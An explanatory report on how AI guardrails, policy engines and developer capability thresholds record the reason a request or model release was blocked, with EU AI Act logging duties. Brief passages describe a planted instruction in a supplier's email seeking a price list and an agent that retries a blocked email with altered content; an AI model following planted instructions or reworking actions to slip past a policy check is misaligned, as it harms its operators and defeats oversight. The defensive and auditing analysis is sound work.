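# When and how a safety constraint is recorded as the reason for an AI decision

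## Thresholds, guardrails, restrictions and the record of a trigger

Companies that build or deploy AI systems set limits on them in advance. Some limits govern a whole model. For example, a developer may promise not to release a model above a certain level of ability without extra safeguards. Others govern a single request or action. Governments add restrictions by law or order. When one of these limits stops something, a person or a program has to record that it did and which limit it was. This is hard to get right, mostly because several limits can apply to the same request and any of them might have been enough to stop it.

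### A blocked email

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) access to its files and email. A user tells the agent to answer a supplier's query, and the agent prepares to email the supplier a confidential price list. Any of four components could stop the message.

The model may decline because its developer trained it to turn down requests of this kind. A classifier, a separate model that scores requests or outputs for a kind of misuse, may flag the message if its score is above a set threshold. A policy engine, software that applies written rules to a request and returns allow or deny, may have a rule against sending confidential files outside the company. The agent's mail account may also lack the right to send external mail, in which case the mail server rejects the message regardless of the other checks' results. All four are guardrails,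 which are checks inside or outside a model that can block, alter or redirect a request, an output or an action while the system runs.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends placing the policy engine between the agent and every tool to check each proposed action. Conventional access control governs who may open a file, but a check on the action can also stop an agent from sending a file it was allowed to read. The engine also receives the origin of the instruction, which matters here because the supplier's query might contain a planted request for the price list. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives a banking example of a fine-grained rule that denies a transfer to a recipient chosen by an attacker but allows a refund through the same tool, because only the refund fits what the user wanted.

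If the model and the classifier let the email pass but the policy engine denies it, the policy engine is the deciding layer, the component whose verdict stopped the action. The trigger is the event in which the message meets the rule's condition and the rule takes effect. The system then writes a decision record, a log entry containing the agent's request, the system's decision and the reason for it. The reason is usually recorded as a reason code, a fixed, machine-readable label that programs can count and compare. For the email, the entry might contain the proposed message, the verdict "deny", the rule's identifier and a code such as `external_confidential`.

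Good codes distinguish between reasons that would all be recorded as "blocked" under a single code. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) has one code for actions that current policy denies and another for cases where the evidence about the policy is incomplete. By default, the first leads to a denial and the second to a review.

A guardrail can also fire without a refusal. Under a fallback, the system sends the flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes a request that Claude Fable 5 declines and Claude Opus 4.8 then answers. The reply includes the name of the model that answered and a marker at the point of the handoff, with the policy area that triggered the classifier. Otherwise it looks like any other reply, so a product that shows users only the text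 hides the trigger from them.

It can be just as hard to tell which layer made the decision. According to Anthropic's guide to billing for fallbacks, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself are both labeled "refusal", and a separate category field identifies the classifier. That field can be permanently empty when a refusal fits no named category, so a developer who finds it empty may not know which component declined the request.

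### Decisions about whole models

A company's decision about whether to train or release a model has the same structure. Tests of the model replace the request, written thresholds replace the engine's rules, and a group of people normally makes the decision. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires further safeguards or a halt. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or an authority will accept. Aviation has long had such limits. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued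 safe flight and landing. Such probabilities are much harder to estimate for AI, which is one reason developers mostly use capability thresholds.

A regulatory restriction is a limit set by law or government order rather than by a company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. American customers therefore lost access because of an order that did not cover them. "Government order" would be a fair entry in their records, but it would leave out the direct cause, which was that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone.

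Crossing a threshold raises a similar difficulty. As the OECD notes, there are no universally accepted definitions, and some people count the required safeguards as part of a capability threshold while others treat them as a response to it. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready and the company postpones the release, one official might record the reason as "capability threshold crossed" and another as "safeguards incomplete", without either being wrong.

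### Applied, fired, decided, cited

People confuse four statements about a rule and a blocked request. We can distinguish them by supposing that the company's policy engine has four numbered rules. Rule 1 permits the agent to send mail. Rule 12 forbids sending confidential files to outside addresses. Rule 15 forbids sending mail to competitors, which do not include the supplier. Rule 20 concerns payments.

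| Statement | When it is true | Rules in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | It covers this kind of request | 1, 12 and 15 |
| The rule fired | The request met its condition | 1 and 12 |
| The rule decided the outcome | Its verdict became the system's verdict | 12 |
| Someone cited the rule as the reason | A record or message gives it as the ground | 12, if the entry is accurate |

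Existing software already has words for most of this. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs an authorization service built on Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The glossary in AWS's *Amazon Verified Permissions and Cedar policy language terms and concepts* distinguishes considered, satisfied and determining policies, which correspond closely to rules that applied, fired and decided. In a worked example from Cedar, a user called Jane wants to view a photo tagged "Private". One policy permits her to do anything with this photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner to view private photos. Her request satisfies both, so it is denied, and the prohibition is the only determining policy. Another policy lets the owner's friends view his holiday photos. It covers Jane and her request, but the photo doesn't meet its tag condition, so the policy applied but did not fire. Cedar's own glossary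 describes the determining policies as the reasons for the decision, so a log that copies them will cite the rules that decided.

The terminology can be misleading. In *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (2026), a rule is "applicable" only once the request satisfies its condition. This report describes such a rule as "fired".

Rule 12 decided what happened to the email only because of the combination rule, which turns the results of several rules into one decision. Under deny-overrides, any prohibition that fires wins. Under permit-overrides, rule 1 would have won and the engine would have allowed the email, leaving only the mail server to stop it. Under first-applicable, the engine uses the result of the first rule in the list that fires, so the outcome depends on the list's order. A record that rule 12 decided the outcome therefore reflects the combination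 rule too, and an entry that includes neither that rule nor the version of the policy in force may be impossible to interpret a year later.

If no policy permits or forbids a request, Cedar denies it by default and returns an empty list of determining policies. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* calls this an implicit denial, as opposed to an explicit denial, where a policy prohibits the action. The accurate reason to record for an implicit denial is that no rule allowed the action. A log format that required an entry for "the rule responsible" would push whoever fills it in towards a false entry.

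Citation can go wrong even when the decision is clear. When several types of policy deny the same request, the AWS error message lists only one of them. Similarly, rule 12 and the mail account's missing rights would each have stopped the email. A denial that two or more constraints would each have produced alone is overdetermined. The log may not show this, because the policy engine stops the message before it reaches the mail server, which therefore has nothing to record. Whether rule 12 "caused" the block is a question for formal theories of causation.

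### The internal record and the disclosed reason

A decision record is an internal document, and the disclosure to the affected person may be shorter, vaguer, or missing altogether. In January 2026, AWS (2026) began including the identifier of the responsible policy in its denial messages, which had previously given only the type of policy. According to the company's security blog, the messages still do not reveal the policy's permissions or conditions, and the same policies allow or deny access as before. Withholding some detail is sensible, since a precise reason can also help an attacker reword the request.

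The form of a disclosure depends on who receives it. *MetaPermit* returns a denial to the agent as a tool result with an instruction specific to the rule, so the human user may learn only what the agent passes on. Anthropic provides a fixed category for programs and a one-sentence explanation for people, and warns developers not to write software that depends on the explanation's wording because it may change.

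Details can also be lost between one system and the next. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a tool for testing models. The tool's documentation, UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, states that when another model answers a declined request, Anthropic's interface does not report the category of the original refusal. Anthropic's guide says the handoff marker includes that category. The two descriptions cannot both be true of the same version of the interface. If Inspect's is right, a tester has a record that a fallback took place but not of the reason for the refusal.

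Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the June order. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The restriction is therefore well attested, but the account of its reason rests on Anthropic's belief. The department may hold a much fuller record of its reasons than it gave in the letter.

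### Who needs the record

A blocked user wants to know what to change, and a true reason can be useless for that purpose. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a test case based on US public-housing rules, in which a family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars admission. A language model, given the rules and the application, cited only the assets as the reason for the denial. A family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be denied again because of the home.

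A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts about a request that guarantees its denial whatever the other facts are, but would not do so if any fact were removed from the set. The family's assets are one such set and its home is another. An explanation has recourse validity if changing some of the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V adds the condition that the person still asks for the same thing. The email example shows why this is needed, since sending the price list to a colleague would satisfy every rule but would not reach the supplier, as the user wanted. With the address held fixed, the obstacles are the confidential file and the restricted mail account. If the explanation cites only the file, the user may prepare a public version that the mail server will reject.

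An engineer reads the same record to find faulty rules. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, ran 14 sample actions through a policy engine that can allow, deny or ask the user, and 13 came out as intended. The exception was a command to delete one temporary folder, which the engine denied when Aravind expected it to ask. A broader rule, written against wiping the whole disk, matched the opening characters of the command and fired before the intended rule could. If the record listed only verdicts, this mistake would look like a successful block, so the record has to name the rule that fired for an engineer to see the error. Fourteen tests by the tool's own developer don't show how often this happens.

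A detailed log can record why a safety check blocked each action without showing whether the block was correct. *POLAR* (2026) presents a system that checks whether an agent's tool call could be reversed, and its logs hold 1,745 blocked decisions, with breakdowns by trigger reason. Nobody had independently labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the logs cannot establish how many blocks were mistaken or how much harm they prevented. Test scores can record even less. UK AISI points out that, by default, the testing framework Inspect typically gives a refused task a score of zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed.

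An auditor needs a record of what an agent attempted as well as what it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that looks up customer records and sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent tried again with altered content, and that a human approved the second attempt. From this log, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a successful evasion of the rule. The paper lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also proves that if checking a rule requires a certain field, such as prior approval, and no relevant entry contains it, compliance is undecidable however many events the log holds, so someone has to choose the fields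 before anything goes wrong.

To check whether a company kept to the limits it announced, a regulator needs a record that ties each decision to a particular limit, and needs to know what kind of limit it was. Most of the refusal categories in Anthropic's guide, such as "cyber" and "bio", concern harm or misuse. Another, `frontier_llm`, covers requests that could help someone develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Safety classifiers produce all of these refusals, and developers receive them in the same form, so an official who counted refusals without reading the codes would mistake some that protect the company's business for public safety measures.

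## How AI developers define their thresholds and document a crossing

A developer that holds back a model because of a threshold has usually written that threshold, chosen who judges whether the model has crossed it, and decided how much to publish. The developer's safety policy therefore largely determines what can be recorded as the reason. Policies differ on what a threshold measures and how sure the company must be before it acts.

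### Measuring harm or measuring ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a template for a risk threshold: an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. The template doesn't specify a period, but suppose the likelihood is measured per year, X is $100 million and Y is 0.1. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year without the system, the company can go ahead only if it estimates the chance with the system at 2.1% or less.

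The paper argues that a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it refers directly to the harm people want to avoid. It also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and it guards against motivated reasoning because the company must decide how much risk it will accept before it sees the risk estimate. A capability threshold refers only to a sign of danger. For example, people can't infer much about the likely damage from a model's skill at breaking into networks unless they also know how many criminals would use it and how well the networks' owners defend them.

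The limit is hard to apply because nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate the 2.1%. If competent analysts put the increase anywhere between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, their estimates don't establish whether it exceeds the limit of 0.1. Koessler and her colleagues add that a company whose release depends on the estimate has an incentive to produce a low one.

They therefore recommend that the company first set risk thresholds, use them to inform but not dictate its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides. A risk model connects the two by tracing how what an AI model can do could lead to harm. In the example, analysts would look for the level of hacking ability at which the estimated increase passes 0.1 points, and testers would then check only for that ability.

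A record entry that reads "capability threshold crossed" can be accurate even though the reason for caring about that capability is in an earlier risk model. If network defenses have improved since that risk model was written, the AI model will still have crossed the threshold, but the threshold may no longer correspond to the risk the company set out to limit. If the entry omits the risk model or its date, a later reader can't tell from the entry that this has happened.

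The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief describes using different kinds of threshold in sequence, and Koessler and colleagues give each kind a similar place. The computing power used in training is a poor guide to risk, but developers know it early and can measure it easily, so it serves as a first filter. Developers then test the capabilities of models above the compute threshold to decide whether they need extra safeguards. A model can leave this process at several points for different reasons, so "below threshold" may mean only that nobody tested it.

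### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains one of the most detailed capability thresholds in any company's policy. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

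For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice each of two baseline rates: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

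Doubling the rate of progress here means squaring the yearly gain, because AI gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the research effort may not produce results twice as fast.

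The definition requires stronger evidence for some elements than for others. Anthropic may either observe the doubling or expect it, automation's role need only be plausible, and further acceleration must seem likely. "Threshold met" could therefore mean a finding about an existing model or a forecast about several future ones. A useful record would state which branch of the definition applied and whether Anthropic had observed the doubling or only expected it.

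The company's experts draft a Risk Report, which goes for approval to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

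Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a separate section on the thresholds that the company had revised since the previous report.

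Yet the first public record that Anthropic had met the research threshold was an amended share prospectus, a document the policy does not mention. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company disclosed the determination there on November 10. It based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the previous version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed eight days earlier, Anthropic had warned that it might meet the threshold imminently. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

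The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day before the November 10 filing. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both documents can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who relied on the system card alone could easily conclude that Anthropic had not met its threshold.

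The two branches also make it unclear what follows from meeting the threshold. A trend across models can meet it, but some of the policy's consequences apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. An outside review is mandatory when a Risk Report covers such a model and omits so much that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development also depend on a model being "highly capable". If the company meets the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it is unclear whether any existing model counts. The policy describes the threshold as intended to reflect the definition of "highly capable", which suggests that Anthropic meant the two to apply together. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

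### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to new legal requirements. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the company was still applying that framework's thresholds in August 2026.

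The framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, so a Critical finding can interrupt work on an unreleased model.

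OpenAI separates the finding from the decision more clearly than Anthropic does. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group also reviews a Safeguards Report and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If leadership rejected the group's advice, "threshold crossed" would be the group's finding, and the decision would need its own reason. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and reasoning for major deployments, but this doesn't guarantee a public account of a model that the company decides not to deploy.

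The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and dependent on the word "automating". An AI system might give human hackers enormous help long before it automated their work. Koessler and her colleagues see the same weakness in capability thresholds generally, since harm could come about in ways that the chosen capability does not track. The commentary also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse. A record that those safeguards were "sufficient" would then depend heavily on its writer's judgment.

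Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of them covers models that help people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm combines likelihood and severity, so this is worded partly as a risk threshold, but the company gives no figure for either. The company relies mainly on tests for early signs of the capability, which it assesses against misuse scenarios. Before an external launch, corporate governance bodies review a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. If a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk to the public that safeguards have not reduced, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities, which is a weaker commitment than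 a promise to publish.

Most of these definitions depend on words such as "significantly", "severe" or "plausible", but the framework that xAI published in August 2025 uses numbers. It requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with dangerous activities such as making weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will assert what it otherwise treats as false. xAI may have changed these limits.

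Given 1,000 restricted queries, a model that answered 49 would pass and one that answered 50 would fail. Two people with the same results would have to record the same verdict, whereas they could disagree about whether "dramatic acceleration" had occurred. But this precision applies only to the test, and a different set of 1,000 queries could reverse the result. A single answered question about a pathogen may also matter more than 48 about petty crime. The 1 in 20 limit is not a risk threshold as Koessler and colleagues use the term, because it includes neither the likelihood of harm nor its severity. It also measures the model's behavior with safeguards in place, so a model able to answer every query could pass by refusing nearly all of them. A pass therefore does not establish that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

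### Safeguards without a finding

A developer that waited for proof of a dangerous capability might apply safeguards too late. Policies therefore either set a warning threshold below the main one or require safeguards as soon as the developer can no longer show that the model is below the main threshold.

Anthropic's first policy took the former approach. It tied tests to increases in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. It also required a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold, so that a model would not cross it before the next round of tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that during the policy's first year it could not make confident predictions about the buffer with its techniques. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for the same purpose. These are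 scores on early-warning tests, set to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the company tests again.

Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, which reversed the burden of proof. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the threshold. If they had passed it, the stronger safeguards had to be in place.

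Suppose a capability threshold is 100 on some scale and testers estimate a model at 90, give or take 15. The true value could be anywhere from 75 to 105. The testers have not found a crossing, but they cannot rule one out, so a developer that follows the stricter standard applies the safeguards. If the estimate were the same but the margin were 5, it would not. The most likely value is below the threshold in both cases, and the decisions differ only because the measurement is less certain in the first.

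OpenAI has applied this standard to a whole model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company reported that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Neither statement is a finding that Astra met the threshold, so a database that recorded both as "Critical threshold crossed" would attribute to OpenAI a claim it had not yet made.

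A decision record would have to keep at least four grounds apart:

| Ground for acting | What the company has concluded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing found | The model has the ability, or the result exceeds the limit | A model that answers 1 in 10 restricted queries under xAI's limit |
| Crossing not ruled out | The evidence leaves both answers open | OpenAI on Astra, August 7, 2026 |
| Crossing expected | The forecast meets the threshold, whatever current models can do | Anthropic's filing of November 10, 2026 |
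| Warning line reached | The model may cross before the next tests | A Google DeepMind alert threshold |

The appropriate follow-up depends on why the company recorded the crossing. If the company recorded it because it could not rule it out, better tests may later do so, and the company can then withdraw the safeguards without contradicting its earlier entry. If the company relied on a forecast, better tests of current models would cast less doubt on its decision. Unless the entries distinguish between these grounds, nobody can later work out how often precaution was unnecessary.

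The difference between these grounds can be very small. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at "less than a factor of 2", based on its leading indicators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls an early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

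A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but the difference would be decisive only if the measurement were implausibly exact. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a wider study, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the study that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Informed people can reach opposite verdicts from much the same evidence when the range is this wide, so the record of a verdict should include the estimate and its margin of error.

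In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to do so for any future model that was clearly more capable. Publication of the report therefore did not indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

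### What became of the pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, under which that commitment is no longer unconditional. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

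Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Its main reason is a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that a list of specific controls for future models was too rigid.

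The policy keeps a conditional version of the pledge in an appendix. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions. Since version 3.1 (April 2026), the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

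The change affects what a full explanation of a pause would contain. Under the old policy, a crossing and missing safeguards were enough to explain one. Under the first condition in the appendix, a required pause also depends on a judgment about other companies. Anthropic might continue because its safety argument is strong or because a rival has caught up. The policy helps distinguish these very different reasons. When the company considers the industry-wide risk high and partly justifies going ahead by comparison with others, its Risk Report must describe the competition and explain how the comparison affected its assessment.

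Mowshowitz objects that a threshold is worth little if whoever set it can change it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, he predicts that a leading lab whose model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He wants companies to honor such crossings even when they think the case should not count. He also expects labs to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically stayed below the threshold, so he is complaining more that the written rule does not determine what labs do than that labs are reckless.

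The evidence on this prediction is mixed. Anthropic revised the research threshold on July 8, one week before the date on which METR thinks a crossing plausible. The new wording excludes a case in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. The company explained that it had wanted to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. The timing does not show that the company changed the threshold to avoid a crossing. Four months later, it declared the threshold met, while judging that its newest released model had not met it. That declaration counts against the simplest form of the objection, but it may not lead to any delay, because the revised policy does not require the company to pause merely because it has met a threshold.

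The rewritten policy replaces fixed requirements with arguments, so much depends on how good those arguments are. The first test was the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been low. Outsiders now have to judge whether a case is convincing, often without seeing all of it, whereas under a fixed rule they could have asked whether a listed safeguard was in place.

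### Commitments and conduct

A policy text is good evidence of what a company has undertaken to do. It can also show when an undertaking has changed, which is fairly easy to check in Anthropic's case because the company publishes old versions with a log of changes. But it is poor evidence that anyone followed the procedure. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider could not have discovered any of them by reading the policy. If a test fails to draw out an ability, the company can mistakenly record "threshold not crossed" in good faith.

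Anthropic's current policy calls for outside reviewers to check about once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from this review, so the reviewers could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report on time without assessing whether its conclusion was correct.

METR's work on the August report went further because its staff could compare the public text with the private one and with other internal data. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's published findings, and some of the forecasts for future models stayed secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were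 commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The November determination rests on forecasts, and the public doesn't have enough of the evidence behind them to assess it.

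## What laws and standards require to be recorded

A developer can choose what to record when a limit stops an AI system from doing something, except where laws or technical standards require certain records. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application because the applicant went bankrupt 14 months ago and the bank does not lend within three years of a bankruptcy. The bank could record just the event, which is that the system rejected application 4711 at 10:42. It could add the rule, such as "lending policy, rule 7". Or it could connect the rule to the applicant's circumstances by recording the reason, which is that the bankruptcy was 14 months ago and the rule requires 36 months.

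Laws and standards written for AI mostly require a record of the event and let the company decide what else to record, whereas some older laws on credit, online content and automated driving require a reason. If the record includes only the event, a reader can't tell a correct rejection from a software fault. If it also includes the rule, the reader knows what to check but not whether the applicant met the rule's condition.

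### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list includes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, so the bank's system would normally count as high-risk.

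Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, follow its performance once it is on the market, and monitor its everyday operation. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects.

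The article requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If a quality filter discarded a blurred image before the search, the article would not require the log to include the image or the filter's result.

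For every other high-risk system, a guardrail's intervention belongs in the log if it is relevant to Article 12's general purposes, and it often will be. If a filter blocks 300 attempts in one night to extract other customers' data, for example, those blocks are evidence of a risk. But Article 12 doesn't clearly require the log to name the filter or the rule it applied, so 300 entries reading "request blocked" might be enough.

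An organization that uses a high-risk system, called the "deployer" in the Act, must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Article 19 imposes a similar duty on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. If the bank reaches its system through the provider's servers and a classifier there stops a request, the bank may have no entry to keep.

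Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The notice would almost certainly have to describe the risk, but Article 26 does not require the deployer to record why it stopped. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to have evidence of who reviews the system, what triggers an intervention and how a case escalates. This advice is sensible, but the Act does not list those items.

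None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an EU amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products, as *Article 12* and *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu show.

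Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, gives August 2, 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A private bank that started using an existing system in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore run it for years without the log that Article 12 describes.

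### The right to an explanation

Article 86 comes closer to requiring a reason. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

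The bank would have to tell the applicant whether its system made the decision or only advised a loan officer, and presumably also that the bankruptcy was decisive. It is unclear whether the bank must also identify rule 7 or disclose the three-year limit. "Main elements" is plural, so an explanation can include several grounds, but the article gives no method for choosing among them. If the applicant's income was also too low, the bank could argue that the bankruptcy alone was the main element.

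*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, the bank should also mention the income. It could do so only if it had checked the income and kept the result. Article 12 does not expressly require the log to contain what a deployer later needs to explain a decision.

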